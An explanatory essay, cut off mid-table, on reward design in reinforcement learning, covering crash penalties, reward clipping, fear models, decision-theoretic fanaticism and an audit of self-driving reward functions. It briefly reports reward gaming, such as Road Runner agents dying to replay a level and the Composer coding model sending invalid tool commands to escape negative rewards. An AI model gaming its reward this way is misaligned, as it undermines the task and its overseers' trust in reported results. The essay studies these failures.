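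Agents can also stall by dying. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents playing the video game Road Runner that got themselves killed on Level 1 to replay it, because they scored more there than on the next level. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also notes that agents typically reach superhuman scores in this game through an exploit quite unlike human play.

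Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in landing a spacecraft on a pad, is a less clear case. Its usual reward function gives 100 to 140 points for landing on the pad, subtracts 100 for a crash and subtracts 0.3 each time the engine fires, according to *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020). Hovering burns fuel for no gain, so a craft that hovers under these rewards has probably failed to learn the best policy. The instructions for a user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still list excessive hovering as something to avoid. To make hovering the best policy, *SALSA-RL* (2025) removed the landing bonus, subtracted 300 points for touching the ground and gave 0.2 for every step in the air.

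Roboticists still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026) includes one to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. When a robot might learn to stand still, some designers reward movement instead of survival time. The walking robot in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gets 0.02 for each step on which it moves forward fast enough, because it could otherwise avoid collision penalties by not moving. This bonus is safely small, since the robot would need 5,000 such steps to match the 100 points for finishing its maze. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot rewarded only for matching a commanded speed never crossed its obstacle, so the researchers added a bonus for keeping its forward speed within a range around the commanded speed.

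A language model can also learn to prefer an outcome that scores zero. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on rewards derived from how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example couldn't bring a negative reward. Cursor then counted invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the effect on editing rates and changed the reward function again.

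## When does a reward function prefer a risk of catastrophe to a safe good result?

An agent that gambles with disaster can look successful for a long time, because most of its gambles succeed. Suppose the parcel robot can choose between two routes. The safe route always works and gives a reward of 10. The fast route gives 30 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot crashes and gets −100. The fast route has an expected return of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17, so the best policy takes it. Over ten trips, that policy averages a total reward of 170 and one crash, compared with 100 and no crashes on the safe route.

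The fast route has the higher expected reward as long as the crash penalty is below 170. The formula for p* still applies, with the safe delivery replacing idling. With a crash at −100, p* is 110/130, or 0.846, which is below the robot's 0.9 chance of success. With a crash at −170, p* is exactly 0.9. Whether the robot is too reckless depends on what happens in a crash. A penalty of 100 may be fair for a dented bumper, in which case the fast route may be the right choice, but it is far too small for an injured pedestrian.

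The penalty needed also depends on how likely a crash is. If the fast route crashes with probability q, the safe route has the higher expected reward only when the crash penalty exceeds 20/q − 30. This threshold is 1,970 for one crash in 100 trips and 199,970 for one in 10,000. If the designer raises the reward for a fast delivery from 30 to 50, the threshold at one crash in ten trips rises from 170 to 350, so a penalty of 200 is no longer enough.

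### Why disaster is often too cheap

Sometimes the designer sets the penalty for a catastrophe too low. For example, one reward function for the driving simulator CARLA has a near-zero weight on collisions. Other causes are harder to see in the list of rewards.

In many tasks, the only penalty for a disaster is that the episode ends. The agent then loses whatever it would have earned later, and discounting caps that loss. If it can earn at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its future rewards are worth at most 100. It would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster in return for any immediate bonus above 10. If it normally earns 0.1 per step, a bonus above 1 is enough.

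How large an explicit penalty must be depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. Suppose that at most H steps can pass between such a point of no return and the harm, and that after the harm the agent loses C at every step forever. In a world without randomness, they prove, the best policy avoids all such points if

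C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 10 steps requires a total penalty of about 11, and a delay of 100 steps requires about 173. The agent can collect reward during the delay, and discounting shrinks the penalty that follows.

Thomas and Luo's group tested the idea on four simulated robots whose episodes ended when they fell over or, for one robot, when its head touched the ground. They removed the usual survival bonuses so that the task reward wouldn't itself encourage safety. The robots had more accidents with C set to zero than with the penalty from the formula. Larger fixed penalties reduced accidents further, but the robots learned the task more slowly.

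*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) changed a standard navigation task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The robot also earned reward for moving towards its goal. Three established learning methods, two of them designed to keep collisions below a set limit, learned to collect reward quickly on short runs that were very likely to end in a collision. The paper then replaced the −1 with a penalty that the robot estimates itself, roughly the gap between the worst and best values it has learned to expect. This change sharply reduced both collisions and returns.

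That penalty is meant to minimize the chance of disaster, whatever the task is worth. For the parcel robot, whose owners accept one crash in 100,000 trips, doing so would be the timid error. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse, and that the method treats a broken vase the same as an injured child unless the designer adds weights.

A crash is also penalised too little if it scores the same as not arriving. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value of 1 for reaching the goal before any failure and 0 for everything else. This works well in a world without randomness, because each policy either arrives safely or doesn't, and discounting only favours the quickest of the safe policies. With randomness, the same scoring would encourage recklessness. Idling and crashing are both worth 0, so p* is 0 and any attempt that might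 succeed scores higher than idling. Right-or-wrong grading encourages language models to guess for the same reason. Discounting can even make a fast, risky route score higher than a slow, certain one. With a factor of 0.99, a certain arrival after 40 steps is worth 0.67, while an arrival after 5 steps with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.86.

### What reward clipping does to a large loss

Scores in Atari games differ enormously in size, and large rewards cause large changes to a neural network during training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) therefore clipped the rewards in training, which made it easier to use one learning rate for seven games. The paper notes that the agent could no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart. The usual method limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so a loss of 100 counts the same as a loss of 1.

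Suppose the robot's designer uses smaller units, so the safe route is worth 0.3, the fast one 0.9 and a crash −100. The fast route still has a 10% chance of a crash. Without clipping, it averages −9.19, so the robot takes the safe route. Clipping changes only the −100, which becomes −1. The fast route then averages 0.71, so the robot takes it instead.

Clipping can also have the opposite effect. It turns rewards of 10, 30 and −100 into 1, 1 and −1, so speed earns nothing extra and the safe route has the higher expected reward, 1 compared with 0.8. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth at least 100 points and eating a pellet 25, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out. When every reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards in effect maximises how often it scores instead of how much, according to *On Inductive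 Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

That happens to suit many Atari games, which is probably why the method lasted. But *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names two games, Bowling and Skiing, that clipping makes impossible to solve. Researchers still use clipping. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language-model agents learned from clipped rewards for intermediate steps, and the limit applied on 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. The researchers don't claim that the clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

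A penalty counts in proportion to how often it is applied. A crash penalty of 200 that is applied in only half of all crashes has the same average effect as a penalty of 100 applied in every crash, and the robot still takes the fast route. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise treats a country's secret breach of an agreement to restrain AI as a gamble, with one payoff if the breach is detected and another if it isn't, each weighted by its probability.

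### Crashes that come from exploration

An agent may crash during training even though the best policy under its reward function is safe. Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, is an example. The grid is four squares high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a path along the far side of the grid takes 17. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so the edge path carries no risk and is the best policy.

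While it learns, however, the agent makes some random moves to discover their effects. If a tenth of its steps are random, with all four directions equally likely, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the eleven squares next to the cliff, so it falls on about one walk in four.

Q-learning values each move as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. It therefore learns the edge path, and the agent keeps falling until it stops exploring, after which it follows that path without falling. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't have prevented the earlier falls, because the edge path would still be the best policy. A related method called Sarsa counts the random moves as part of the agent's behaviour and learns the longer loop.

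Slips caused by the environment, unlike those caused by exploration, continue after training. In Russell and Norvig's grid, for some per-step penalties, even the best policy ends at the bad exit 2.7% of the time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the chance of slipping in a small world with lava and found that their agent learned a larger penalty as slips became more common. A designer can often tell the two cases apart by switching off exploration and counting the crashes that remain. For a robot on a real road, crashes during training matter too.

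### Agents that forget the danger

Learning can go wrong in another way when disasters become rare. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn it moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the player's position, so it increases toward the top of the hill, but if the player goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends.

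The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of neural network that learned to play Atari games, soon finds a good policy, but with further training it drifts into always moving right and falls. Once the agent stops falling, falls make up an ever smaller share of the experience it learns from, so the network forgets them, while the reward keeps rising to the right. A large penalty for falling helps only briefly, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the fall. The reward function doesn't cause this failure, since its best policy stays on the hill.

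Lipton and colleagues address the problem by adding a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state is within a few steps of catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the agent stores the states just before it in a permanent "danger" collection and earlier states in a "safe" one. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each collection, even when catastrophes have become rare. The agent multiplies the model's estimate by a constant called the fear factor and subtracts the result from the value it learns for each move.

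In Adventure Seeker, with a warning distance of five steps and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a warning of five steps sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended it to 20. Showing an ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often didn't help.

The Atari results are less clear. Agents with fear models lost fewer lives and scored more in Asteroids. In Seaquest they scored more but died about as often, which suggests they found a way to trade lives for points. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, so the comparison mostly shows that the fear model sped up learning.

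Fear also changes the objective. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most the fear factor times the probability that the original best policy is in the danger zone. With a factor of 40, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, if the best policy spends more than a fortieth of its time there. That could happen in Adventure Seeker, where the best rewards lie near the edge.

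Later methods kept the learned estimate of danger and used it in other ways. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a "safety critic" that estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and a fixed penalty for reaching one. Thomas and colleagues compared several methods that use such critics with their own, which plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and applies a large penalty. One of the critic-based methods switches to a backup policy when the critic predicts danger, and another rejects actions that look too risky. The planning method did as well or better at the tasks, with far fewer accidents. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, a network with a memory produces the fear signal. Changing the fear threshold produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders, so this remedy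 can also make an agent too timid.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

In the cases so far, a large enough penalty could always make the safe option preferable. But a gamble can also be preferred because its prize is enormous. A gamble that pays V with probability q, and nothing otherwise, has a higher expected value than a certain 10 whenever V is more than 10/q. If q is one in a billion, V must be more than 10 billion. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble preferable.

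In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

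Any theory of how to value gambles must therefore accept one of three unpleasant conclusions:

- It is reckless: for any sure gain and any tiny probability, some finite prize at that probability is better.
- It is timid: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

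Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two. For someone who maximises expected utility, the choice between them depends on whether utility has an upper limit. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as one prominent risk-sensitive theory does, also leads to recklessness unless utility has a limit. Ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't easily avoid the problem either, because we can describe any outcome in such detail that each version of it is improbable enough to ignore.

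Suppose the utility of x extra years is x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The person then accepts six swaps and holds a 99.4% chance of a million years. They refuse the seventh, even if it offers a trillion times as many years. A million years already has a utility of 0.999, so more years can't add enough utility to make up for a 0.1% smaller chance.

This seems sensible for the devil's tickets, but it has odd consequences elsewhere. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years isn't worth one more second of misery on tails. And if the limit applies to the value of the whole world, great happiness in remote galaxies long ago could make helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today almost worthless.

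Recklessness also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than every outcome it can produce. Someone who had just won any amount from it would give up the winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

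Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion for moral choices. He imagines a donor who can either save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets, or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He concludes that funding the research is better, although he shares the intuition against it. He argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

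One of Wilkinson's arguments is that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number shouldn't change the ranking of the options. A limit on utility violates this. With the formula above, a 90% chance of 2 years is better than 1 year for certain, but a 90% chance of 2 million years is worse than 1 million for certain. Wilkinson agrees that this would be reasonable for money or apples, which matter less as they accumulate, but he objects to treating moral value itself that way. His objection assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it.

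Another argument, about the ancient Indus Valley, starts with a donor who thinks the long shot is no better than the sure thing, and would think so whatever fixed amount of value the past contained. She doesn't know how good life was in the Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, adding that unknown value to both options gives the long shot at least as good a chance as the sure thing of reaching any given total, so she has to prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that she would stop preferring it if she learned the true value, whatever it was. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than accepting the long shot from the start. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended a version of the Indus Valley argument against objections from Russell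 and Goodsell.

A lower limit on utility is harder to defend than an upper one. Near the limit, a disaster can become vastly worse while its utility barely changes, so an agent would accept a much worse disaster in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of one. Reward clipping sets such a limit at −1 per step, so an agent trained on clipped rewards prefers a 9% chance of losing a million to a 10% chance of losing 1.

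## What did an audit of reward functions for self-driving cars find?

Self-driving research is a good place to check how common these errors are, because nearly everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions against that judgment in an audit that appeared first in 2021 and then in a journal in 2023.

The researchers gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and a few from respected venues on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. Collisions seem impossible in one of the ten, which left nine to test.

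For each of the nine, they estimated the returns for crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving successfully. When a paper gave too little information to work out the route's length, they assumed 1 km. They also generally assumed that the car drove at the speed that earns the most reward and incurred no avoidable penalties before the crash.

The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator shows how the estimates work. Its reward function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely outside its lane. If a collision wrecks the car completely, it subtracts 0.00002, the same amount it gives for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A successful 1 km trip at 60 km/h therefore scores 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. If the car swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway, it scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A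 parked car scores 0.

### Seven of the nine score the crash higher

The table gives the returns for all nine. The last column, an extra calculation from the same assumptions, shows how many seconds of good driving offset all the penalties from a crash.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrived | Driving that pays for the crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town driving, CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0.1 s |
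| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 0.2 s |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | no penalty |
| Town driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 1.8 s |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | 0.3 s |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | 6.7 s |
| Town driving, rewarded for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.1 s |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | never |
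| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | never |

No p* exists for the reward functions in the first seven rows, because even a guaranteed crash halfway has a higher return than staying parked. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine papers they examined less closely, but from reading them they expect a similar proportion to fail.

The usual cause is that the car gets a reward for speed or progress at every step but only a single penalty for a collision. The reward function in the row with the motion planner adds to the problem by also penalizing the car at every step for driving below its desired speed, so a parked car keeps getting penalties until time runs out after six minutes.

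### The two that get the order right

The intersection task comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues. Their reward function gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. If crossing takes four seconds, a success is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit costs 1, and crashing halfway costs 10.1. The indifference probability is then

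p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

About five successful crossings therefore make up for one crash. Knox and colleagues convert this ratio into a distance. A successful crossing covers about 20 metres, and a failed one covers half that distance before the crash. At p*, the car makes 5.06 successful crossings for every crash, so it drives (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision.

The pedestrian task comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. The audit puts p* at 0.962, which means about 25 successful trips per crash, or one collision every 1.02 km. The audit lists a crash return of −515.71, but the penalty formula gives that value for a collision at zero speed. At the speed the audit assumes, the formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published p*.

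For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collision rates for American drivers of different ages. They also estimated a rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. The LeTS-Drive reward function, the stricter of the two, would still favour sending out a driver who crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to both papers, because a kilometre of intersections or crowded streets is more dangerous than an average kilometre of driving, and police reports leave out many minor collisions. But even without converting the figures to kilometres, few people would accept a car that crashes on one crossing in six, or on one trip in 26 through a crowd.

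### How much depends on the assumptions

The seven wrong rankings don't depend much on the assumed length of the route, because the reward from at most seven seconds of driving is enough to offset a crash. The assumed speeds matter more, but most of these functions reward speed, so the policy with the highest return wouldn't be a slow one.

The distances for the other two are less stable. If a LeTS-Drive car hit someone at 5 metres per second instead of the assumed 1.35, the penalty would be about eleven times larger. The break-even rate would then improve to one collision every 11.5 km, compared with roughly one every 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers.

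A longer time limit makes it worthwhile for the car to take a bigger risk. Isele and colleagues also tested intersections where the view is blocked, and there the car has 60 seconds. The longer limit raises the total penalty for waiting from 1 to 3, and if a crossing still takes four seconds, p* falls from 0.835 to 0.65.

The audit leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. All seven rankings remain wrong when each paper's own discount factor is applied. For the CARLA paper, whose first author thinks the team used a factor of 0.99, a crash halfway is worth about 161 and an arrival about 169. Crashing therefore reduces the car's return by about 5%, compared with half when there is no discounting. For the intersection, discounting raises p* only to about 0.87.

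One of the seven reward functions that prefer the crash is for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight prefer the crash. The sample is also small, and the nine papers date from 2017 to 2020. The cars were trained in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody.

A wrong ranking also doesn't mean that a trained car will crash often. Under CARLA's reward function, arriving is worth twice as much as crashing halfway, so a car that can drive well gets more reward by doing so. The ranking matters when the car can't drive safely. For example, a car trained on that function would be expected to set out even in a blizzard that makes a crash certain.

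### What a realistic penalty would do to a beginner

Suppose the CARLA team wanted the car to drive only if it could average at least 100,000 km between collisions. On 1 km routes, that means 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Each success is worth 1,003 more than staying parked, so the crash return would have to be

−1,003 × 99,999.5 ≈ −100 million.

The collision penalty would rise from 0.00002 to about 100 million, or roughly five trillion times its published value.

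Under this reward function, an untrained car that crashed on half its trips would have an expected return of about −50 million from driving, compared with 0 for staying parked. After enough practice to crash only once in a thousand trips, it would still average about −99,000. Staying parked is therefore the learner's best choice through almost all of its training, but it learns nothing about driving while parked. This is the usual objection to heavy penalties.

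For the beginner that crashes half the time, driving beats parking only if the crash return is above −1,003. That is about 100,000 times milder than the return needed for a car that is ready for the road. A designer who lowers the penalty until the beginner starts moving will therefore end up with one that makes driving worthwhile even at that crash rate.

### Tuning by trial and error

Many designers seem to have chosen their reward functions by trial and error. Eight of the ten author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed theirs. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent behaved well enough.

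Knox and colleagues object to this practice for several reasons. The reward function is supposed to define the problem, so changing it to help one learning algorithm changes the problem to suit that algorithm. A comparison with other algorithms then favours the one used for tuning. The weights may also fit only the conditions in which they were tested. For example, designers probably train the agent for longer once they have settled on a reward function, and nobody has checked what the weights encourage in a more experienced agent.

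"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" describes two cases in which trial-and-error reward design is acceptable. Designers may tune extra rewards that only guide learning, as long as they keep these separate from the real objective. If watching an agent makes them realise that the objective left something out, they may also correct it.

The papers in the audit rarely separated rewards meant to guide learning from rewards that define the objective. Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward functions that scored how the car drove as well as the outcome, for example by penalising lane changes or any departure from the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, including eight of these 13, and found that none of the eight identified which rewards were guidance.

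Tuning by hand catches some errors. Knox and colleagues found no reward function in the sample that led to blatantly catastrophic behaviour, such as driving in circles to collect progress points. They suspect that designers had noticed such behaviour and tuned it away. Designers are less likely to notice that a reward function penalises crashes too lightly, because a system that is still learning to drive crashes often whatever the penalty is.

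Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to reward design in 2023 with *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. It has since become a research topic of its own, with papers such as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar habits. Most of the papers they reviewed add up separate rewards for safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Others weight the terms, usually by hand. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty, which treats a scrape at walking pace the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only validation method they found was the audit's set of checks, and they doubt that anyone could carry out all of them by hand for complex traffic. Their review covers at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues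 examined, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't calculate returns, so it doesn't show how many of the newer functions prefer a crash.

A larger survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems.

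Some recent papers give enough numbers for a rough calculation of p*. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) use self-play, in which many simulated cars learn by sharing the road with one another. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle. The table counts only the rewards for arriving and for one collision, and assumes that idling is worth 0. The collision penalty in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* depends on speed, so the table assumes 10 metres per second.

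| Reward function | Success | Crash | p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | −0.75 | 0.43 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, lightest penalty | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, heaviest penalty | 1 | −4 | 0.80 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.29 |
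| The same, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0.38 |

All of these functions rank success above idling and idling above a crash, which improves on most of the audited functions. But none has a p* as high as the 0.835 of the 2018 intersection reward, and their true p* values may be even lower. The *Ethics-Aware* paper also rewards speed and progress, and a car keeps those rewards if it crashes later. In *Building reliable sim driving agents*, a car can continue after a collision, so hitting another car and then reaching the goal earns 0.25, more than staying parked.

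Light collision penalties are sometimes deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw each simulated driver's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 to produce a varied population of drivers. The model receives the weight as an input, so a user can choose the most careful setting after training. Even at that setting, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts only 2 points, as much as the car gains by reaching eight waypoints, although it also ends the drive.

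*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* (2024) uses a formula much like the one in the audit's roundabout task, but with a collision penalty of 200 instead of 10. The car still earns a reward at every step equal to its speed in metres per second, so at the desired 8 metres per second, about 26 steps of driving make up for a collision. The full formula also subtracts 200 whenever the car is dangerously close to hitting something ahead, so most crashes should take more steps than that to make up for.

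*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) goes further and cancels reward the car has already earned. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and a whole stretch scores −5 if the car hits something or strays more than half a metre off the road at any point, regardless of earlier progress in that stretch. Within a single stretch, a crash therefore always scores below standing still. But the car keeps its reward from earlier stretches, so on a longer drive, crashing halfway could still score higher than never setting out.

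Some designs still penalize waiting heavily. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. The car may score better by crashing into the obstacle, because the penalties for lack of progress eventually exceed the collision penalty. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. *CORAL* (2026) has an idling penalty that builds up over time, and it raises the reward for reaching the goal as training moves to harder stages. Unless the crash penalty rises too, the larger goal reward lowers p*, so the car should accept more risk as it becomes more skilled.

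### A wrong ranking that trained a good driver

The reward function in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) still scores a crash above staying parked. It gives the car one point for each percent of the route it completes, and less if the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. Staying parked scores 0, crashing halfway scores 49, and arriving scores 100. *CaRL* cites the audit but keeps the penalty small so that driving doesn't score worse than staying parked early in training.

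Their car nevertheless crashed much less than earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it was trained on 30 times as much data as earlier work in CARLA used. On a benchmark of long CARLA routes, its collision rates were 0.01 with pedestrians and 0.36 with vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach, a popular earlier system. A system of hand-written rules still did better, with rates of 0.00 and 0.18.

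Roach's reward function was more elaborate and rewarded the car for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the maximum reward for speed. Some cars trained on this reward function learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red light. Many eventually stopped doing so, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

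CaRL's result confirms that a reward function can rank a crash above parking and still produce careful driving, because a car that crashes can't earn reward for the rest of the route. But the function still rewards too much risk. Ignoring discounting, a car that always covers 80% of the route safely and then stops scores 80, while one that finishes 62% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest averages 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 49 = 80.6.

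Knox and colleagues pointed out another problem with counting only progress. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that arrives on half of all days and never leaves on the others. As commuters, the researchers would much rather have a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

Another paper, *BXRL* (2026), follows a simulated car that learned to take the risks its reward function encouraged. In the first million steps of training on a highway, the car learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the score had reached 0.85. The car then learned to speed up and had more collisions, because the extra reward for speed was greater than the extra penalties.

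Other recent experiments had the opposite problem. *DriveMind* (2025) compared its own method with several older reward functions, including one that only penalizes collisions. Under that reward, arriving and staying parked are both worth 0, so p* is 1, and a car with any chance of crashing does best by not moving. Cars trained with only negative feedback ended up barely moving.

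## When an agent does nothing, is the reward at fault or the learning?

A car that barely moves when its reward function only penalises collisions is following the best policy for that reward, so it needs a new reward function. But an agent can also sit still under a reward function that favours moving, because it never learned how to succeed. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but changing the reward function in the second case may only replace a sound objective with a worse one.

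A designer can usually tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault by comparing the return for doing nothing with the return of a trajectory that people agree is good, such as one from a human demonstration or a hand-written controller. Both returns should use the rewards and discount factor from training. If the good trajectory scores higher and the agent could repeat it reliably, idling isn't the best policy and the learner has failed to find a better one. When outcomes depend on chance, the designer has to average the return over many runs of the same policy, including those that crash.

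If any policy earns a higher return than idling, the reward function doesn't favour idling, and the learning is at fault. Finding a policy that earns less is inconclusive, because a better one might still beat idling. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for any suspicious behaviour, which involves changing the observed trajectory as little as possible to remove the behaviour and calculating both returns. If the original, worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

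### A car parked in a valley

Continuous Mountain Car, a standard exercise, shows how much the test's result depends on the trajectory chosen. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. At each step the agent chooses a force between −1 (full power left) and 1 (full power right).

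In the standard version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force from the score, and reaching the flag adds 100. An episode lasts at most 999 steps. A parked car scores 0. A car that used full force on every step and reached the flag on the last one would lose 99.9 and score 0.1. Without discounting, every success therefore scores higher than a parked car, so a parked car is always a learning failure.

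*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) gives the penalty as the square of the force, which is ten times the standard penalty. The paper cites the standard environment, so the factor of 0.1 may be missing from its text. With the higher penalty, a success that takes 150 steps at full force scores −50, and parking looks like the better choice. But that drive is wasteful, and the table compares it with two better ones, calculated from the published equations of motion for a car that starts at position −0.5.

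| Drive | Steps | Return, cost 0.1 | Return, cost 1 | Return, cost 1, discount factor 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay parked | 999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
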